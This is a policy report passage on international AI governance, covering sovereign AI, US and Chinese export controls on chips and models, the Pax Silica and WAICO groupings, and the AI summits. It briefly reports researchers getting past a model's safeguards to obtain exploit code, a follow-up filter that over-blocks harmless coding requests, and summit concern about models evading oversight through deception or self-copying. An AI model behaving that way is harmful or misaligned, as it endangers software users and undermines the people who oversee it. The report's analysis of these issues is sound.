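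Official statements are more direct evidence against the claim. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A year later, Kenya became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. India's 2025 guidelines list loss of control as a risk. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and none of these governments spends much on preventing such disasters.

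Some governments have gone further on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on these weapons, which the United States has long resisted. The Global South was again divided when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the weapons that December. India was one of four states to vote against it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

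Governments in the Global South tend to put other problems ahead of the risk of an AI disaster, but mostly not because they doubt the risk. A minister in Nairobi can accept that a frontier model might cause a disaster and still work on getting electricity to schools, because the minister can do something about electricity. Poorer countries may be more exposed to such a disaster, since many have weak health systems and old software that attackers can easily break into. But their governments have little influence over the labs that create the danger, so they have less reason than the labs' home governments to make reducing it their first demand.

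This could change quickly after a serious incident. It could also change if the countries with frontier labs gave other countries real influence over safety decisions, because a government has more reason to study a risk when it can affect those decisions.

### Does "sovereign AI" buy independence?

Many of these plans promise sovereign AI, and companies are responding to the demand with what Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls "sovereignty as a service". Nvidia sells chips to governments, and its chief executive tells them that every country needs sovereign AI. Cloud companies sell versions of their services that keep data inside the country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase domestic control in some ways but often "reconfigure" dependence.

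The health ministry from the first section wants to summarise patient notes. If it rents a model from an American cloud company with a data centre in the capital, the notes stay in the country. But the company still controls the service, and American law can compel it to hand over data it stores abroad. If a local telecoms company owns the data centre, that problem mostly goes away, but the chips are still Nvidia's and the model may be Meta's or Alibaba's. Almost no country is sovereign by the strictest of the three tests in Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, which is based on the nationality of the chip supplier.

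Critics also object to the cost of sovereign AI. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that developing countries have high debts and little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies badly. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) points out that computing uses more land, water and energy than any other part of sovereign AI. If a government spends its AI budget on a data centre, the equipment may be outdated in five years, and the government may have to buy from the same supplier again.

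Defenders reply that this sets an impossible standard. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out what it depends on at each layer, finds more than one supplier and insists on standards that let it switch. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* defines sovereignty as having real choices, and says a country gains leverage by becoming indispensable in some part of the AI ecosystem. It also warns governments not to use sovereignty as an excuse to avoid the best models. (The institute's major donors include Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells sovereign cloud services, so it is not a neutral party.)

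The reply is sound, but some countries will find leverage hard to get. The Gulf has money and energy, and India has a huge market, but Malawi has nothing comparable to offer. National policies also tend to target the wrong things. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and conclude that governments name familiar end products, such as language models, but overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them, sometimes even where they already hold a position in supplying them.

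Whether sovereign AI spending is worthwhile depends on which kind of dependence it removes. Owning chips protects a country from a sudden cut-off, because installed chips keep working if Washington stops issuing export licences. But the country will eventually need new chips, so it can still fall behind. Local data sets and trained engineers last longer and remain useful whoever supplies the hardware. A health ministry that rents modest computing power, keeps its medical data in good order and has staff who could move the system to another model in a month would be safer than one that relies on a national supercomputer only the vendor knows how to run.

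## Who controls access to chips and advanced models?

A country that imports chips or rents models depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. For the best chips, that is nearly always the US government, because American companies design them. In 2026 Washington and Beijing also began to treat their countries' strongest models as technology they might withhold from foreigners.

### How the chip controls work

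The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the controls covered China's whole AI industry because Chinese policy gives the military access to the best commercial AI, so controls aimed only at the military would not work.

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to export a controlled chip. The bureau judges applications for some destinations on their merits, but for others it starts from a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban.

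The controls apply mainly to chips above a certain total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

The 2022 rule also considered how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Manufacturers could get around this test by understating the speed or making it adjustable after the sale, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that the bureau dropped the test in October 2023.

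American law can cover advanced chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment can need an American licence. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese company from selling a Taiwanese-made chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

Renting computing power remotely was the big gap in US export controls. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins'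 *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it.

### From country tiers to data centres

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for access to advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, let 18 allies import them fairly freely and continued to shut out China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states, could import small quantities, or larger ones through approved data-centre companies that met security standards and quotas, according to King & Spalding.

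The rule annoyed allies as well as chipmakers. The European Commission objected that the list of 18 left out some EU members, such as Poland. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally repeal the rule.

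President Trump's administration then loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, the bureau reviews applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 has a total processing performance similar to the H100's but more memory. Applications to sell China Nvidia's newer and faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

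The H200 rule puts many conditions on sales to China. They must not delay orders from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as are shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States, so Taiwanese-made chips enter the country first and the government can tax them there. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government raised tariffs on chips of this class at the same time.

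The January rule made it easier to sell an H200 to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to its subsidiary in Malaysia, because sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad stayed under a presumption of denial. But some companies may have thought that the bureau had also stopped enforcing that restriction when it shelved the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 the bureau clarified that such sales had needed a licence since 2023 and still did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The unexpected guidance suggested that Nvidia's best chips might already have reached Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*.

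The bureau's mid-November rule went further by restricting rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that already does this must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites, and an owner that later starts serving Chinese customers also needs a licence.

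The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, each with about the same TPP as an H100, so a Chinese lab that rented a cluster like that would be well over the limit. A Chinese retailer running a customer-service chatbot on rented chips would probably stay under it.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, but an Indonesian telecoms company needs one. Whatever its purpose, the exemption favours American cloud companies over the local providers that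 many governments want to build up.

The rule came out amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, enforcement depends partly on how well the two presidents get along.

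Some members of Congress want to limit the executive branch's discretion over chip exports. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, and have the Commerce Department track chips. Tracking might also help check compliance with an AI treaty.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have probably limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. China's small share of the world's compute and Moonshot's trouble serving its customers are consistent with this. The controls on chipmaking equipment have also caused problems. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that one Chinese company's operations stalled because it could not get "bottleneck equipment".

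But Chinese models are still only about seven months behind the frontier, so if the controls were meant to keep China far from it, they have failed so far.

This is partly because Chinese companies found ways round the rules. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia chips through other firms, according to CSIS, and SenseTime was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries. Labs also used large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. The controls aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor.

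Supporters of the controls can reply that nobody has tried a strict version of them. For most of the period Chinese labs could rent the chips they couldn't buy, and since January they have been able to apply for H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance and says that H200 sales will help China develop better frontier models. Critics can reply that strict controls would give China even more reason to develop its own chips. Both are probably right, because a tighter rule could hurt Chinese labs next year and still leave Washington with less influence in ten years.

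It is also unclear how much of the compute gap the controls caused, because American technology companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and might have pulled ahead anyway. The rental rule will be a better test of the controls' effect. If they matter, Chinese labs that relied on data centres in Southeast Asia should fall further behind during 2027, unless they can replace the lost capacity with H200s or Huawei chips.

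### The 18-day ban on Fable and Mythos

The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted open models. The bureau never enforced the model controls either, and formally removed them in November 2026.

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive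 to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order had no list of countries. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) points out that it covered citizens of allies. Britain got no exemption, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

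The government did not publish the order, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the government gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau privately tell a company it needs a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

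Mayer Brown finds both uses new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated answering a foreigner's question over the internet as an export, after holding for years that remote access to software was not an export. The second ground also does not explain why a Canadian or Japanese user would need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) agrees that private letters of this kind are common in the chip trade but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

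A report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards triggered the order. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But if the tests are right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

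The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

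The formal ban lasted 18 days, but in practice users abroad were cut off from Mythos 5 for longer. A week after the controls ended, only some American organisations had the model, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised ad hoc policymaking, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

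The existence of Mythos caused more alarm in China than the loss of access to it. Officials worried that Washington would use the model to find weaknesses in Chinese systems, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed a Mythos of its own.

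### China's draft controls

China was considering restrictions too, according to the same Reuters report. Over the previous month, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Officials also discussed making theft or leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The report relied on three anonymous sources, two of whom said that any limits might apply only to future models.

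The discussions led to a public proposal on 16 October. China would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since that day, but that the longer list was still a draft in late October.

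China's draft and the American order restrict different things:

| | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two models from one company | 23 AI technologies |
| Foreigners using a model online | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| Running a model on servers abroad | Needed a licence | Controlled if the model contains restricted technology |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Proposed, with registration already required for some transfers |

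China's exemption for online use protects its companies' sales. If Beijing ever refused to let a lab publish the weights of its best model, foreign users could still pay to use the model online, but they could not run it on their own servers.

Beijing is not publicly known to have refused any request so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The account also said that AI companies could carry on commercially "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). However, a Chinese lab may now need the state's consent before it publishes its next model.

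Stricter rules may be coming. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a three-level system in which developers would simply file basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. The top level would stop the most dangerous weights from spreading, a real safety measure for foreign governments that fear misuse, but to those that rely on Chinese models it would look much like the American order.

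### What the controls mean for other countries

Keeping a dangerous model from spreading gives defenders time to prepare. Open models took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools, which is long enough to fix many software flaws if defenders can use the stronger model to find them. But when the government first relaxed the June order, it let only approved partners use Mythos 5, and those Anthropic reconnected were American. A power company in Nairobi would have had to wait, perhaps until attackers had an equally capable model. Restrictions on models therefore protect other countries much better if their hospitals, banks and power companies can get early access too.

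Chip controls may cause longer delays than controls on models, because chips are physical goods that a lab can't download. They also affect many people who pose no danger. An Indonesian university that wants to train a Javanese-language model needs the same chips as a company secretly working for a Chinese lab, and a licence officer in Washington has to tell the two buyers apart.

The June order did little immediate damage to most foreign users. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so a health ministry that used Fable 5 to summarise patient notes could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening. But the ministry would have learned that an American official can remove a model without notice or a published reason, even if the ministry's country is an ally. It could prepare for this by keeping a tested open model on its own servers, and the best one available would probably be Chinese. American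 controls meant to hold China back can therefore push cautious buyers towards Chinese models.

China's draft makes that choice less attractive than it was a year ago, though a copy on the ministry's own servers would keep working whatever Beijing decided. American controls can also affect chips that are already installed. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that bought its chips years ago may need American permission to rent them to a new Chinese customer.

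Governments would find controls easier to accept if they could predict them. The chip rules are complicated and change often, but they are public, so a buyer can look up a chip's total processing performance and see whether it needs a licence. There is no equivalent threshold for models. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish one, using a category in the existing regulations. Before signing a contract for a model, a foreign government could then check whether Washington might cut off access to it.

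## Must countries choose between an American and a Chinese bloc?

The United States and China can each withhold AI technology that other countries need. Each has also gathered a group of partners, the United States in Pax Silica and China in WAICO. A country can belong to both for now, as Kazakhstan does, but Reuters reported in August 2026 that American officials were preparing to make their partners choose.

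The United States also has a wider circle of partners, the countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty that sets up an international organisation | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement |
| Signatories | 38 | 25 | 35, including Pax Silica members |
| Examples | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Italy | Kazakhstan |
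| Main subject | Access to AI, training, technical standards | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | Trusted partnership on AI and economic security |

### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The 29 countries that signed that day included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, Xinhua put the number of founding members at 38.

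The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, helping different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

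Xinhua reported in July that WAICO will put training and other help for developing countries first. It is also supposed to match countries that have AI technology with countries that want it, and to support the UN's work on AI.

Official summaries of the agreement leave out many legal details. Xinhua mentions that it covers WAICO's structure and decision procedure but describes neither, and doesn't mention funding. The members are to treat each other as sovereign equals, which suggests either one vote each or decisions by consensus. The smaller members could overrule China if a majority can decide, but China could block anything if WAICO needs consensus. Whoever pays for the staff in Shanghai will have some influence under either rule.

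WAICO does not seem to be operating yet. A country that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until it ratifies. China became the first country to ratify the agreement to create WAICO on 6 November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about preparations to set the organisation up. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the news agency Tatar-inform reports.

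China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (Dergay, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, notes that these could range from degrees to short courses. Even if China reserved every place for WAICO's 37 other members, each would get only about 27 a year. But the places seem to be open to the Global South in general, and so do the AI cooperation centres China plans with the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. A government might therefore get most of what China is offering without joining WAICO.

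### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

Pax Silica focuses more on supply chains. At its launch, the State Department spoke of joint investment across the supply chain, from minerals to frontier models, and of protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern. This suits countries such as Japan and South Korea, which already make important parts of the AI stack and want reliable customers and suppliers, but it offers less to countries without minerals or factories.

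Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration at the launch, yet it is one of the five countries for which the Commerce Department introduced new chip licences in November. Three of the others (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are in WAICO. There is no sign that the department considered membership of either group.

The AI Opportunity Statement is even vaguer. «Астана» телеарнасы's *Қазақстан AI Opportunity Partnership бастамасына қосылды* (2026), a Kazakh television report, describes it as a joint statement on trusted partnership in AI, technological progress and economic security. At least ten of its 35 signatories have told Washington that they want to work with it on AI but have not signed Pax Silica's declaration on supply chains.

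### Who belongs to what

Kazakhstan is the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that is also in WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. So 62 countries are in at least one of the two groups, and about 130 of the UN's 193 members are in neither. Even if no other country that signed the AI Opportunity Statement is in WAICO, about 120 are in neither group and have not signed the statement.

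Most governments have joined neither group, and the groups are much smaller than the word "bloc" suggests. Still, the memberships look like two camps because only one country belongs to both.

The largest countries outside WAICO are the United States, the EU member states and India. The United States has stayed out because it objects to global governance of AI in general. Dergay writes that Europe is sceptical, although Chinese officials are open to European members and do not rule out turning WAICO into an official UN body.

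India joined Pax Silica, the American group, in February 2026. India is a rival of China and wants to sell AI to the same developing countries, so it has little reason to help build WAICO, an organisation in Shanghai that would match those countries with suppliers. India's absence weakens WAICO's claim to represent the Global South, because about a quarter of the Global South's people live there. Pax Silica has a similar weakness, since Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have joined WAICO and stayed out of Pax Silica.

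### The letter

The State Department drafted a letter warning all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that any of them that also joined China's initiative would lose their place in the American coalition. Reuters first reported this in August in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026).

*US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, relays parts of the American officials' draft reported by Reuters. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They called Pax Silica a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

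The draft's argument is weak in places, partly because Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and at least ten of the governments on the mailing list had never signed it. Xinhua says that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else, so it is hard to see which of WAICO's expectations would conflict with Pax Silica's. A conflict is more likely when a government buys AI technology, because a package under the American exports programme can't include a Chinese model or partner, whatever agreements the buyer has signed.

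It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when officials would send it or whether they might change it first. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both groups on 22 October, so if Washington made the threat, it had not carried it out by then.

Li Yong, a Chinese trade expert whom Qi and Yin interviewed, responded by accusing Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" and warned of two separate sets of AI standards. China has little to lose by presenting itself as the side that doesn't make countries choose, because many would choose Nvidia's chips over WAICO if it did.

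### How Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up to the American initiatives in Washington in late June 2026. Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) calls the statement the "AI Opportunity Partnership". Three weeks later Madiyev was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the conference there, ahead of the UN secretary-general, and began in Mandarin. The local newspaper Ақ Жайық reports that he also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana.

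Oil brings in about half of Kazakhstan's export earnings, and the government hopes that AI will become an export industry too. It needs American hardware for that. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, plans to invest $10 billion in data centres with 100,000 chips at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. That would be more than twice as many chips as in India's national pool. The minister hopes to have the first 186 megawatts running in 2027. Kazakhstan's two main language models are also built on the open weights of an American company, Meta.

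China's contribution is harder to measure. During the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan signed more than 70 contracts with Chinese partners, worth over $15 billion in total. They include a partnership with Huawei and work with another Chinese company, Hengtong, to expand the data-centre site. Dergay describes the contracts as covering several sectors, so only part of the total is for AI, and it does not show that China is investing more in Kazakh AI than the United States is.

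It is hard to tell how much either membership helped. Kazakhstan got its H200s before it joined Pax Silica. It signed the agreements with Firebird the month it joined, so one may have helped the other, or officials may only have announced everything at once. The Chinese contracts are also hard to attribute, because they came with a presidential visit as well as a signature on the WAICO agreement.

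If Washington did force a choice, Kazakhstan would have more to lose in the short term by leaving Pax Silica than by leaving WAICO. Ekibastuz needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, and the US government, which runs Pax Silica, also decides on export licences. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, it would lose its seat in an organisation that has yet to start work. But China is a neighbour and a major trading partner, and Tokayev could hardly leave WAICO without offending Xi after offering to host its first meeting. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan belongs to both because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

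Other countries may find this hard to copy. Kazakhstan has cheap coal power, minerals and a location between Russia and China, so the United States and China both have reasons to keep it as a partner. A small country with none of these could also sign both documents, but it would have less to bargain with if either objected.

### Two sets of rules, or two loose clubs?

People who fear a split can point to both governments' plans for technical standards. WAICO intends to harmonise standards among its members, and the United States wants its own to spread with its exports. If the two sides adopted different rules for how an AI system records its decisions, a Kenyan company that sold software to hospitals in Nairobi and Tokyo would have to build and certify it twice. Larger companies could afford that more easily, so the split would do most harm to the small firms that governments in the Global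 South want to encourage.

So far neither group is known to have adopted such a standard, and the evidence suggests they are more like loose clubs. Pax Silica isn't binding, WAICO promises not to interfere with its members' other partnerships, and Kazakhstan has benefited from both sides. Even American companies have trouble keeping to one side. Apple has been testing memory chips from two Chinese makers because of the worldwide shortage, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Qi and Yin, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration didn't want Apple to buy them.

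China is also working through groups with members in both camps. At the BRICS summit in September, for example, Xi proposed an AI open-source community. BRICS includes India and the United Arab Emirates, both members of Pax Silica, as well as WAICO members such as Brazil, Russia and South Africa. CKGSB Knowledge describes the proposal as part of China's effort to lead in developing and governing AI. The community could bring Indian developers into projects built on Chinese models without India joining WAICO. But it is still only a proposal, and it would duplicate one of WAICO's functions.

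A split could still come through chips and contracts rather than treaties. If Washington began refusing licences to WAICO members, or Beijing let only friendly countries download its best models, governments would have to choose even if no standards changed. The clearest warning sign would be a country losing a chip deal because it had joined WAICO. The November licence rule isn't evidence of this, because it also covers Singapore.

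### What the two groups do about advanced AI

Neither group has announced any test, threshold or reporting duty for frontier models. WAICO's stated aims include safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, but its work plan is about access and industry. Xinhua assures members that WAICO will not put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. Limits that prevent a disaster might count as necessary, but governments that joined for training places and cheap models would probably not expect to discuss them.

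China's own principles for AI cooperation go further. Dergay's summary says they call for human control of AI, measures against misuse, and systems for early warning and emergency response. They also reject what China calls the overextension of national security, by which it mainly means export controls. A discussion of safety in WAICO, as in China's domestic safety framework, could therefore easily turn into one about access to chips.

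In Pax Silica, security mainly means reliable supplies and keeping sensitive technology from rivals. That agenda would not cover a frontier model that deceived its testers. The group includes countries that matter for any future limit on compute, such as the United States and South Korea, but it uses that position to help its members build more AI.

Another obstacle is that the United States and China belong to different groups, so a testing standard adopted by only one group would not cover the other country's labs. WAICO could more easily help with warnings. Many of its members use Chinese open models, and their hospitals and banks would benefit if China promptly told them about dangerous flaws in those models. The work plan that Xinhua describes does not include such warnings.

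## What have the AI summits and the United Nations agreed?

Pax Silica and WAICO have set no tests or thresholds for frontier models, so any worldwide agreement on safety would have to come from somewhere else. The two main candidates are the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and the United Nations. They have produced declarations, resolutions, a scientific panel and a forum for debate, but a government or company could ignore all of these without breaking international law.

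### Four summits

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
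| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm is still the best-known sentence from any of the four summits. The commitments are much weaker than the warning. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agree to identify shared risks, develop their own policies to deal with them and support an international research network, but they repeatedly qualify such commitments with "as appropriate". They say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encourage them to be open about how they meet it.

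The Seoul summit produced the most specific safety text of the series. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the ministers' statement. In it, ministers say severe risks could come from AI models that can help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds above which a model would be too risky without extra protection, and hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit.

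China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, according to The Independent. Its reasons are unclear. One may have been that the leaders' declaration the day before, which only the United States and its partners signed, promised to promote "democratic values".

A Chinese company did join the summit's other agreement. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, G42 from the Emirates and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if, in extreme cases, they could not reduce its risks enough, according to the British government's press release. The pledge was voluntary, and each company could decide how much risk was too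 much.

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs, energy and public-interest AI. The Paris statement called for AI to be open, inclusive and sustainable, and said little about severe risks. China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

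The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatories of any AI summit declaration, but it committed them to little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The declaration's seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Safety comes under the pillar on secure and trusted systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary.

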